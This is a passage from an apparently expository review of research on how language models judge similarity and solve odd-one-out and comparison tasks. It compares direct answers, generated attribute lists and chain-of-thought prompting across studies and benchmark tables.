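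All these scores depend on the exact prompts. Ozturkler and colleagues tested one format each for chain of thought and ThinkSum, and found chain of thought highly sensitive to small changes in wording and examples. They also tried three ways of calculating an odd-one-out answer and reported word association as the main result because it worked best. They didn't pick the best of several versions for chain of thought, so a better prompt might have scored higher than 0.64.

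### Generated knowledge, one statement at a time

Generating facts before answering predates ThinkSum. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had models explain how two possible answers differ, for example peanuts and raisins in taste, or forests and fields in how densely plants grow. They drew on the argument that naming a relevant difference takes less work than describing everything about both items. This is a reason to prefer a list of differences to two full lists of features, where most entries may be irrelevant to the choice.

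Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, removed the need for fixed templates. They showed GPT-3 five questions, each with a helpful fact, and had it write up to 20 statements about a new question. Another model then answered the question once without help and once with each statement. If $q_0$ is the bare question and $q_m$ is the question with statement $m$ in front, the score of answer $a$ is

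$$\max_{0\le m\le M}p(a\mid q_m)$$

so the most confident single prediction wins. For "Sponges eat primarily", one model initially gave "cartilage" a probability of 0.95. With the statement that sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms, it gave "krill and plankton" 0.99.

The statements raised the accuracy of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, by 7 to 10 points on three tests of commonsense and school science. Models already trained on the task gained 0.2 to 3.6 points. The smallest gain was on CommonsenseQA, where random sentences did just as well. GPT-3 also gained 9 points on questions about everyday numbers, such as how many wings a penguin has, when given its own statements. A model can therefore benefit from facts it generated itself, as Gekhman and colleagues later found with factual recall.

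Even here, accuracy on the science questions levelled off at 20 statements and then declined as more were added. The scoring rule may be responsible. A false statement that produces a very confident answer overrides any number of true ones that produce moderately confident answers, and a longer list is more likely to contain such a false statement. Recency can't explain the decline, because the model saw only one statement at a time.

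Giving every statement some influence worked slightly less well than using only the most confident prediction. Accuracy on these questions was 48.2% without statements, 58.3% with the most confident prediction, 56.3% with the probabilities added and 55.9% with them multiplied. Many statements are probably unhelpful, so including them all weakens the effect of the good ones.

To see how statements mislead T5, experts labelled a sample of those that had changed its answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Of the statements that made a right answer wrong, the experts judged 39% harmful, 21% helpful and the rest neutral. Most of the harmful statements were false, but removing false entries from an attribute list wouldn't prevent all of these errors, because most of the misleading statements didn't look harmful to the experts.

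### Newer models and related puzzles

There seems to be no published test that compares direct answers, step-by-step prompts and attribute lists on the same odd-one-out questions, using models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from other word puzzles and from tests that vary the reasoning setting.

One such puzzle is the *New York Times* game Connections, in which a player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. As in an odd-one-out question, the player must find what some words share and others lack. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Finds NYT Connections Game Defeats Best AI Models* (2024) reported that the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved 18% of more than 400 games. In another early test, New York University's Tandon engineering school found that chain-of-thought prompting gave a "notable boost".

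Reasoning models then improved quickly. The BAAI FlagEval Team (2025), in *FlagEval Findings Report*, gave models 31 newly published Connections puzzles, four times each:

| Model | Reasoning off or minimal (%) | Reasoning on or high (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.1 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.7 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.2 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, original | 28.2 | 55.6 |
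| Qwen3-235B, 2507 versions | 70.2 | 50.8 |

The last row compares two separately trained models, so training may explain why the reasoning version did worse. The scores in the middle column may not come from direct answers, because on another set of word puzzles the FlagEval team saw many models with reasoning off write extremely long chains of reasoning in their visible replies. A later update added Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 96.8% in a single run, so an attribute list could hardly raise its score on these puzzles.

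Reasoning also helps current models find a word that links several clues. In *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 test puzzles in Dutch, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. For instance, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69.9% with reasoning off and 88.8% with maximum reasoning. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 54.1% to 79.0%. People averaged 54%.

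These puzzles also bear on list length and order. With maximum reasoning, Sol solved 10.3% of them with one clue and 63.2% with two, so adding a second clue helped a great deal. The team tried the three clues in all six orders and found that order had little systematic effect, even for small models. But people had chosen these clues so that each added information, and three short clues leave little room for recency effects. A generated list of eleven sentences, some repeated, is a much harder test.

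Researchers already use both kinds of prompt for odd-one-out tasks. In one task in *No More Free Lunch* (2026), a model must find which of 55 passages are about a different topic. The prompt instructs it to state the majority's attribute and the outliers' attribute before listing the outliers. Scores under that instruction alone can't show whether naming the attributes helps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) uses a language model to find the word that doesn't belong in a list, to check whether the other words form a coherent topic. The model must answer with "only the single intruder word and nothing else". If that format makes a model miss intruders it could otherwise find, as it did with GPT-3, the topics will look less coherent than they are.

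## Similarity rankings compared with human judgments

Unlike the odd-one-out puzzles, most similarity questions have no intended answer, so researchers usually compare a model's answers with people's. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-3 with people in three ways. GPT-3 matched people much more closely when it answered yes-or-no questions about features than when it rated similarity directly.

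### Three ways to ask about 30 things

The team chose 15 tools, such as hammer, anvil and lawn mower, and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as cobra, turtle and toad. They used three sets of human judgments:

- Features: in an earlier Belgian study, 1,003 people had listed features of everyday things in Dutch, and four raters had then judged which features were true of which items.
- Triplets: 18 American online workers each answered 200 questions about which of two words was more similar in meaning to a third.
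- Ratings: ten online workers rated all 435 pairs from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar).

GPT-3 did the same three tasks. It had to reply to the triplet questions with one word and to the rating questions with one number, so these were direct answers.

The team turned each method's results into a map, with 30 points in three-dimensional space and similar things close together. They compared maps by their squared Procrustes correlation. In effect, this slides, turns and resizes one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other, and then measures the fit. If $h_i$ is the position of item $i$ on the first map, measured from the map's centre, and $m_i$ is its position on the second map after fitting, the score is

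$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert h_i-m_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the two maps have the same shape, and a score of 0.8 means one accounts for 80% of the variation in the other.

The human maps agreed well, despite the differences in language, country and task. The score was 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings. GPT-3's maps accounted for these percentages of the variation in the human ones:

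| GPT-3's method | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, after checking | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Triplets | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

The triplets accounted for 82% of the variation in the human features, and they matched the human triplets slightly better than the checked features did. The paper nevertheless concludes that the checked features aligned moderately well with the human features but the triplets did not, which is a harsher assessment of the triplets than these figures support.

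The paper's title also overstates the result for GPT-3. The maps from GPT-3's features and triplets had a similarity score of 0.72, the same as those from human triplets and ratings. The main mismatch was in GPT-3's ratings, which accounted for less than half of the variation in either of its other maps.

All these percentages are a poor measure of fine distinctions, because the items fall into two very different groups, tools and animals. The team drew the triplets at random. In 52% of such triplets, exactly one option belongs to the same group as the target, as when the target is a shovel and the options are an alligator and a spanner. In another 26%, neither option does, and people had to decide, for example, whether an anvil is more like a caiman or a tortoise. If everyone matched tools with tools and animals with animals, and guessed whenever that didn't settle the question, two people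 would agree on 76% of triplets, which is close to the actual figure of 75%.

A wide gap between two groups can also produce a high $R^2$ by itself. If the gap made up 90% of the variation in each of two maps, and the rest was unrelated, $R^2$ would be about 0.81. This may explain the paper's reserved assessment of the triplet results. GPT-3's checked features put turtle near tortoise, as the human features did, but its triplets arranged the items within each group very differently.

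### Checking every feature against every item

GPT-3's features did well only after a second step, called feature verification. The team first asked GPT-3 five times to list the features of each of 30 items. This produced 580 different features, and therefore 17,400 possible item-feature pairs, but the lists included only 786 of these pairs, about 26 per item. The team then asked a yes-or-no question about every pair, such as "Are alligators ectothermic?" This raised the number of positive entries to 7,845, about 262 per item.

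An empty cell in the first grid means only that GPT-3 didn't mention the feature, which may still be true. The table below uses features the paper prints for three of the tools. The entries marked "true, not listed" come from common knowledge rather than GPT-3's recorded answers.

| Feature | Saw | Axe | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool | listed | listed | listed |
| Has a handle | listed | true, not listed | listed |
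| Has a blade | true, not listed | listed | no |
| Cuts lumber | listed | no | no |
| Chops wood | no | listed | no |
| Pounds nails | no | no | listed |

Suresh and colleagues compared lists by their cosine similarity. For lists $A$ and $B$ of yes-or-no features, this is

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

or the number of shared features divided by an average of the two lengths. On the raw lists, the saw scores 0.67 with the hammer and 0.33 with the axe, so it seems to be more like a hammer. Adding the two missing entries changes the scores to 0.58 and 0.75, and the axe wins. Nothing on the raw lists was false. They were misleading because GPT-3 mentioned the handle for one tool and the blade for another, much as a person might.

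Even with verification, the double counting that changed the ranking in the whale example could still occur, because the team counted "has neck" and "has long neck" as two features and didn't merge synonyms. Verification would also fill the grid with false entries if the model answered yes too often.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) examined that second risk on a much larger scale in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*. This time people listed the features, and models only checked them. Suresh and colleagues note that people tend to list a long neck for giraffes and swans but for few other things, yet when asked, most agree that a beer bottle and a cello have one too.

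To test how reliable a model's checks were, the team had people judge whether each of 10,545 pairs correctly matched a concept with a feature. The judges disagreed about roughly 40% of the pairs, so the team compared the models' answers with only the 6,122 unanimous judgments. Flan-T5 XXL, an older Google model, labeled too many pairs true. Using GPT-4o to recheck those labeled true worked better than using either model alone. After this two-stage check, the average concept had about 700 features instead of 20.

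The team then picked 1,424 triplets on which the raw and verified lists led to opposite answers. With the raw lists, for example, an accordion came out closer to a geyser than to a flute, and with the verified lists it came out closer to the flute. The majority choice among 31 students matched the verified lists 86% of the time.

The difference is large, but the 86% applies only to triplets chosen because the lists disagreed. The raw lists were also short because fewer than five people, on average, had described each concept. Longer raw lists would probably have done better.

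Newer models still leave out a lot when they list properties freely. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared models with people on 93 words and focused mostly on abstract concepts. Models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling, the best score that the variation among people allows, when they rated the words on given dimensions such as emotion, but 31.8% when they listed properties themselves.

For the whale question, this favours checking all three animals against the same list of features over listing each animal's features freely. A prompt could have the model list features of all three animals, pool them, and then answer yes or no for every feature and every animal. But in both verification studies, a program compared the finished lists, and neither team had a model read the verified features and then choose. In the odd-one-out experiments, including a list of differences in the prompt had mixed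 results.

### Agreement with people and agreement between methods

Suresh and colleagues also had some of their models reason step by step before answering, which brought the models' maps closer to the human ones. But it improved agreement between the methods in only some of the models, and never to nearly the level found in people.

It may seem odd that a model's maps can all move towards the human map without moving towards each other. Suppose two maps account for shares $p$ and $q$ of the variation in the human map. When it is positive, the smallest possible correlation between the two maps is

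$$\sqrt{pq}-\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

If each map accounts for 50% of the variation in human judgments, the lowest possible correlation between the two maps is zero, so they may be unrelated. If each accounts for 80%, the lowest possible correlation is 0.6, so each map must account for at least 36% of the variation in the other. Two methods are therefore guaranteed to agree closely with each other only if both agree very closely with people.

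Coherence between methods is similar to internal consistency, which for rivers meant that a model's choices matched the numbers it gave. A low score matters in practice here too, because someone who asks GPT-3 for similarity ratings gets a different account of what resembles what from someone who asks it to choose between two options. Compared with the same human triplet choices, GPT-3's triplet choices scored 80% and its ratings scored 14%.

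Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a close match between model and human judgments may weaken or disappear when answers are elicited differently. Claims that a model judges similarity as people do, or that step-by-step reasoning helps, should therefore specify the question format. Such reasoning may improve ratings, which were poor to begin with, but do little for triplets.

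### What predicts agreement on triplets

Two later studies compared many models on triplets. Both found that training a model to follow instructions brings its judgments closer to people's, but they differed on how much model size matters.

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, tested 32 models on 2,539 word triplets, each of which at least 17 people had judged. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The team asked each model for a one-word answer and also examined its internal representations to see which of the two options was closer to the target.

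Larger models' written answers agreed with the majority much more often. Among Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, agreement rose from 44% with 0.5 billion parameters to 79% with 7 billion. Google's Gemma 2 9B reached 83%, slightly above the average person. The internal measure didn't rise with size, and even some of the smallest models scored about 80%. These internal scores are somewhat inflated because the team reported each model's best layer. Still, the small models seem to have had information about similarity that they didn't use in their answers, as GPT-3 did with the odd-one-out puzzles.

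*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models on 128 everyday things. Each model answered 35,000 triplet questions, and the team compared the map of similarities built from its answers with one based on 4.7 million human judgments. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies, was the strongest predictor of agreement with the human map. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.14 without it and 0.46 with it, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.10 without it and 0.46 with it.

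Part of that gain may come from models answering the question more often. A model without instruction tuning may continue the text instead of choosing an option, which would produce a poor map even if the model contained the relevant information. But Linhardt and colleagues found that instruction tuning also improved the internal measure, which doesn't depend on a written answer, in several model families. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 66% to 79%.

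Larger models also did better in the study by Studdiford and colleagues, but size had no clear effect of its own once the team accounted for other features, such as the width of a model's layers. The best model, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored only 0.49, but this is not directly comparable to GPT-3's 0.80 on human triplets. The 128 things covered many categories instead of two, and the maps had 30 dimensions instead of three, so a model couldn't score well just by separating tools from animals. The people in this dataset also judged pictures, while the models were given only names.

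Neither team switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Linhardt and colleagues told their models to answer with exactly one word, and Studdiford and colleagues told theirs to respond only with the item name. The studies do contain some indirect evidence about reasoning:

- Linhardt's team also tested two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. With up to 2,000 tokens to reason, the larger one matched the majority on 80% of triplets, close to Qwen 2.5 7B's 79%. It gave no usable answer on 7%. If those counted as wrong, as unusable answers did elsewhere in the study, it was right on 86% of the rest. But both reasoning models were built on versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so the comparison isn't a clean one.
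- Studdiford's team had three models for which they could measure the effect of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way of training models to reason. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.42 in Llama 3.1 8B, barely changed in OLMo 13B, and fell from 0.36 to 0.24 in OLMo 7B.
- Across models, agreement with people correlated at 0.71 with scores on the general knowledge test MMLU, but only at 0.36 with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps.

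These results don't suggest that the ability to reason does much by itself to make a model's similarity judgments more like people's. They leave open whether a given model does better when it reasons about a given triplet.

### Reasons before or after the score

No published experiment from 2026 seems to switch a reasoning mode on and off for the same similarity triplets. The nearest is a test with word pairs by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who needed a model to score both similarity and relatedness for *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*. Coffee and beer are similar because both are drinks, while coffee and a mug are related because people use them together, but they aren't similar. The team had DeepSeek-V4 score 659 pairs for both qualities and compared the scores with human ratings, changing only where the model wrote its reasons.

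| When the model gave its reasons | Correlation for similarity | Correlation for relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| After the scores | 0.828 | 0.809 |
| Before, in one sentence | 0.873 | 0.835 |
| Before, in two sentences | 0.879 | 0.837 |

Reasons written after a score can't affect it, so the first row is effectively a direct answer, provided the model did no hidden reasoning. This is a better control than most because the model wrote an explanation in every condition. With 659 pairs, the gain for similarity is larger than chance would explain, but the small difference between one sentence and two may not be.

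Writing the reasons first also roughly halved how much one quality affected the model's rating of the other, which may explain much of the benefit. The prompt defined both qualities at length, with scales and examples, and a sentence of reasoning lets the model apply those definitions before it gives a number. When the team cut the prompt to bare definitions but kept the reasoning, the correlation for similarity fell only to 0.869, while the correlation for relatedness returned to 0.809.

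Extra computation can also help in other ways. Averaging the scores of DeepSeek-V4 and two other models, all of which gave reasons before scoring, raised the correlations to 0.892 and 0.880. The team didn't report an average of several direct answers, which would show whether reasoning helped more than asking again.

The result applies to questions that define "similar". When a question doesn't, the model has to choose a meaning, and reasoning might lead it away from the usual human interpretation. Reasoning has a comparable effect on everyday words. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), switching it on made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some" or "or" more literally.

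Measuring the effect of reasoning requires switching it on and off, rather than comparing a model's long and short chains of thought. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), models chose between social media posts in moderation dilemmas. They matched people's choices on only 51–63% of the pairs they reasoned about longest, but on 75–95% of the pairs they reasoned about least. The paper attributes this gap to greater ambiguity in the first group, which would make models reason longer and agree less with people even if the reasoning did no harm.

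### Whether people's answers are the right target

The title of *Cat, Rat, Meow* comes from a triplet in which most people said that "cat" is closer in meaning to "meow" than to "rat". Every model without instruction tuning represented "cat" as closer to "rat". People matched "dryer" with "lint", while the models matched it with "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest from a few such examples that people sometimes match words by association when models match them by the type of thing they name.

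Neither answer is clearly wrong. An attribute list would probably favour "rat", since cats and rats share fur, whiskers, four legs and a tail, while a meow is a sound. A model that listed attributes and followed them could therefore disagree with people on this triplet while still giving a good answer about which two things are alike.

Experts and lay people can also disagree about what type of thing an item is. One of the 30 items in the 2023 experiment was the blindworm, a legless lizard. Most people would presumably say it is more like a snake than a lizard. A zoologist might well say it is more like a lizard, because it has eyelids and can shed its tail. If a model lists those features and then gives the zoologist's answer, its agreement with human judgments falls, although many users would consider the answer an improvement.

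Some of the disagreement between people and strong models could be of this kind. Studdiford and colleagues found that several small open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, though GPT-5.4 does far better on other tests. The score can't show whether GPT-5.4 was making mistakes or drawing distinctions that most people don't.

In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) worry about the opposite error, treating expert consensus as if it were everyone's understanding. They argue that this happens when similarity datasets rely on small groups of expert annotators, as many do. They instead asked 115 volunteers which of two pairs was more similar, and took disagreement as a sign that several readings are reasonable. That makes sense for a search engine or an online shop, whose users are mostly not experts. But the volunteers were recruited through social media, so they aren't a cross-section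 of the public either.

Even with the right group of people, matching the majority is an odd goal, because a model can score higher on the usual measure by varying its answers less than people do. Suppose that 60% of people choose "meow" and 40% choose "rat". A model that always answers "meow" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers "meow" 60% of the time and "rat" 40% of the time varies exactly as people do, but it agrees only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). Comparing the model's proportions with people's would avoid this problem, but it requires many human judgments of each triplet and repeated answers from the model.

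Often the simplest remedy is to specify the kind of similarity in the question. "Do zoologists class a blindworm as a snake or a lizard?" has a correct answer, so a tester can measure accuracy. For "Which does a blindworm look more like?", ordinary people's answers are a sensible standard because the question is about appearance. If the question is only which animal a blindworm is more similar to, and a model's agreement with people changes after it lists attributes, the model may have judged better, judged worse, or interpreted "similar" differently.

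## When describing the items first lowers accuracy

Unlike the blindworm question, many questions have a known answer, and models get some of them wrong more often when they write out their reasoning before answering. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to look for such cases, choosing six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. They tested 2024 models on these tasks with and without a chain of thought. Performance was clearly worse with a chain of thought on three of the six.

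### Faces that fit the same description

The task most like a similarity-ranking question is recognizing a face. In a 1990 experiment, people watched a video of a bank robbery and spent 20 minutes on something else. Some then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. When they had to pick the robber from eight faces that fitted similar descriptions, 38% of those who had written a description were right, compared with 64% of the others. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a later replication found that the effect was nearly as large as in the original when people wrote the description after the same 20-minute delay, but much smaller when they wrote it straight after the video.

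Liu and colleagues left out the video and the delay. They gave a model an image of a face, then five more, and asked it which of the five showed the same person. They used an image generator to make 500 of these problems. The faces in each problem had the same race, gender, age group and eye colour, and the same hair length, colour and type. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step".

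| Model | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 |

All six models scored lower with a chain of thought, though the drop for InternVL2 Llama3 76B was not statistically significant. Guessing would score 20%. The weaker models fell below that because they often replied that all the images showed the same person, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they compare faces.

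Tversky's contrast model shows why a list of the seven attributes can't solve these problems. If $f$ adds up the weights of individual features, a feature shared by all five candidates changes all five scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking. A perfect list of the seven attributes therefore produces a five-way tie, and a model that relied on it alone would be right 20% of the time. The faces differ in features such as jaw shape and eye spacing, but these differences are hard to describe precisely enough to tell two similar people apart.

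GPT-4o scored 51.2%, well above 20%, so it was still using something other than the shared attributes. In one published example, it chose the wrong image because the ear shape and hairstyle matched those of the first face. Hairstyle could hardly help distinguish the faces, since the team had given them all hair of the same length, colour and type.

But shared attributes can't fully explain the drop. In a follow-up with 100 problems, each face had a different description, so an accurate list should usually have identified the right one. GPT-4o scored 61% when it answered directly and only 32% with a chain of thought, a much bigger drop than before. Perhaps it described the faces wrongly, or lost track of which image was which. To test the second possibility, the team showed it two faces at a time and asked whether they were the same person. Chain of thought still lowered accuracy, from 72%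 to 62%, which suggests that confusing the order of the images isn't the main cause. But with 100 problems, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

### Answering from the sentence instead of the picture

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) studies how writing interferes with seeing, using simpler questions such as which of two shapes is in front. On 2,850 spatial questions, a short chain of thought significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised that of one. Neutral filler of the same length, placed in a separate turn, left accuracy within 2.3 points of direct answers. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. The harm therefore came from what the models wrote, not from the extra length or from losing sight of the picture.

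In another test, Zhang took 151 photographs with questions about left and right and mirrored each one, which reversed the correct answer. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture, direct answers from seven models averaged 69.6. Zhang then gave each model the mirrored picture along with the reasoning it had written for the original, minus the conclusion, and the average fell to 3.4. Once a model had written that the cup was on the left, for example, it almost always answered accordingly, even when the picture showed the cup on the right.

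Writing a statement first therefore tends to help when the statement is more accurate than the model's direct answer would have been, and to hurt when it is less accurate. When Zhang replaced the first statement about which shape was in front with a true one, five of the six models tested beat their direct answers by 14 to 35 points. But even after correctly writing that F is in front of K, some models often got "Is K behind F?" wrong.

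Zhang also tried something close to a fixed attribute list, a form in which the model entered each object's position, which object was partly hidden and which was in front. On one set of pictures, five models using the form regained 13 to 20 points of the accuracy they had lost with free reasoning, but two models still did worse than with direct answers. On a set designed so that size gave no clue to depth, models filled in the "front" entry, the deciding attribute, correctly for only 50% to 73% of pictures, where guessing would get 50%.

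### Grammars and exceptions

Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested also did worse at learning a pattern from examples. As in an odd-one-out puzzle, the model has to work out what a set of items has in common, though this isn't strictly a comparative question. The team generated 100 artificial grammars. Each is a network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and any path from start to finish spells a valid string. A model saw 15 valid strings and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the others had one letter changed.

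GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time with direct answers and 64.4% with a chain of thought, where guessing would score 50%. A chain of thought also lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B by 6 to 9 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.9% with direct answers and 67.7% with a chain of thought.

In one published failure, GPT-4o wrote incorrectly that all the examples had seven letters, and so it rejected the six-letter string DGBDQC, which was valid. Nine of the 15 examples were shorter, and five of those had exactly six letters. Claude 3 made a similar mistake in the oval puzzle, where it wrote a false rule and then followed it. Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a sensible method for these grammars, raised its chain-of-thought accuracy to only 68.4%.

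The paper's 36.3-point drop in accuracy comes from comparing two different models. On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 57.7%. The team couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they used GPT-4o as a substitute for a non-reasoning version, and the gap also reflects any other differences between the models. An appendix gives a fairer comparison, in which GPT-4o used a chain of thought on what seem to be the same 440 problems and scored 62.5%, still a drop of 31.5 points.

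The vehicle task involved a rule with exceptions. A model saw descriptions of ten vehicles one at a time, guessed whether each belonged to Class A or Class B, and then learned the right answer. It repeated this in a new order until it got all ten right or had completed 15 rounds. Whether a vehicle suited a warm or a cold climate predicted its class 80% of the time. Its transmission, seat covers and number of doors did not help predict its class. Each vehicle also had its own licence plate, and the earlier guesses and feedback stayed in the prompt, so from the second round a model could use the plate to look up the vehicle's class.

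| Model | Average rounds, direct answer | Average rounds, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the number that the climate rule gets right. In the first round, when it had nothing to look up, it did better with a chain of thought than without. Looking for a general rule works well for new items, but not when the answers are already in the prompt.

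The right instructions removed the gap, but naming the right attribute, which is all a fixed attribute list does, wasn't enough. When the prompt told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and not the other features, it succeeded in only 11 of 30 trials with a chain of thought. When the prompt instead told it to check first whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it succeeded in 14 of 15. With both instructions, GPT-4o got every vehicle right in the second round of all 15 trials, with or without a chain of thought.

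### Choosing an apartment

Written reasoning did much better when the model had to compare long lists of features. In the original experiment, people briefly saw 48 statements about four apartments, one at a time. Those who then did a distracting task chose better than those who deliberated. Liu and colleagues gave models 80 statements about each of four apartments, covering good, bad and neutral features. They grouped 300 sets of apartments by how far the best apartment was ahead of the next best. In the table, the number before each arrow is for direct answers and the number after it is for a chain of thought.

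| Model | Large lead (%) | Medium lead (%) | Small lead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 → 95 | 62 → 72 | 50 → 62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72 → 84 | 57 → 58 | 35 → 50 |
| GPT-4o | 80 → 87 | 57 → 56 | 47 → 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 → 20 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points, while GPT-4o improved only when the lead was large. Llama 3.1 70B often gave no answer after reasoning, so its sharp drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how well it judged the apartments.

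The task's design helps explain the gains. To decide which apartment was best, the team had GPT-4o rate how much each statement would matter to an average tenant, from −5 to 5, and averaged the ratings. In the printed prompt, the team also told the model that it would receive the tenant's likes and dislikes along with the statements. In their reasoning, models mostly added up the importance of the features, which is close to the arithmetic where written steps have helped most. A small lead was 0.1 to 0.3 points per statement, or 8 to 24 points over 80 statements, which a model can detect by counting carefully but may miss if it judges quickly.

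Real preferences aren't always a simple sum. Liu and colleagues point out that a nearby grocery store matters much more if the apartment has a kitchen. They also acknowledge that their version favours models over people, because a model can reread every statement. The results therefore show that models can combine a long list when its weights are known, but not that they choose sensible weights themselves.

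The last two tasks showed no consistent pattern. In one, the model had to decide whether two statements, such as "if A then always B" and "A but not B", could both be true. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of statements but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2% to 68.2%. In the other task, the model had to work out how full a second glass must be to pour at the same angle as the first. A chain of thought did not significantly change any model's accuracy on this task.

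### What separates the gains from the losses

Accuracy in these results seems to depend on whether words can express the information that decides the answer, whether that information appears correctly in the written text, and whether the model gives it the right weight.

| Task | Can words express it? | Does it get into the text? | Does it get the right weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching faces | Only roughly | Probably seldom | Shared features may count for too much |
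| Artificial grammar | Yes, with effort | A false rule may replace it | The false rule can decide the answer |
| Vehicles | Yes, as a licence plate | Yes, it is in the prompt | No, the climate rule outweighs it |
| Apartments | Yes | Yes, it is in the prompt | Mostly, since the ratings only need adding |

The entries are an interpretation, since the team didn't test these conditions separately. But they fit the human research, where describing something already in words (a spoken statement) didn't make people worse at recognising it.

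A river's length meets all three conditions if the model recalls it correctly. For the whale question, words can express every relevant attribute and a reasonable list will include most of them, so the main risk is that the model weights them badly. Asking which of two photographed dogs looks more like a third is closer to the face task. If all three are brown, short-haired and medium-sized, listing those attributes can't settle the question. Before relying on a list, it helps to check whether the options differ on at least some of its attributes.

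These conditions are more useful than a general rule that models do badly wherever thinking hurts people. Liu and colleagues present the human findings as a way to find risky cases, but they don't claim that the findings are a reliable predictor or that models think as people do. They also note that adapting the experiments for models may have removed some of the harmful effects.

To check whether their approach finds failures better than chance, they compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. None of 100,000 random samples from those experiments had as large an average drop. But the drop averaged only 0.3 points across the 47 results that the paper prints as accuracies, and without Llama's three apartment scores there would be an average gain of about 2 points. The human findings pointed to tasks where a chain of thought does worse than usual but often doesn't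 lower accuracy.

### Results on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of all six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, but several studies have tested similar tasks. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama used simpler artificial languages in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025). In one task, a model saw a sequence of letters, each followed by a 1 or a 0 showing whether the string so far was valid, and had to predict the last digit. Asking for a chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.7% to 67.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86.9% to 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 83.6% with either prompt, but it is a reasoning model and may well have reasoned under both.

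GPT-5 reached 96.7% accuracy when the prompt explained what kind of rule had produced the digits and asked for a chain of thought. GPT-4o reached only 67.8% with the same prompt. Like the instruction about licence plates, the explanation described what to look for, but only the stronger model could use it.

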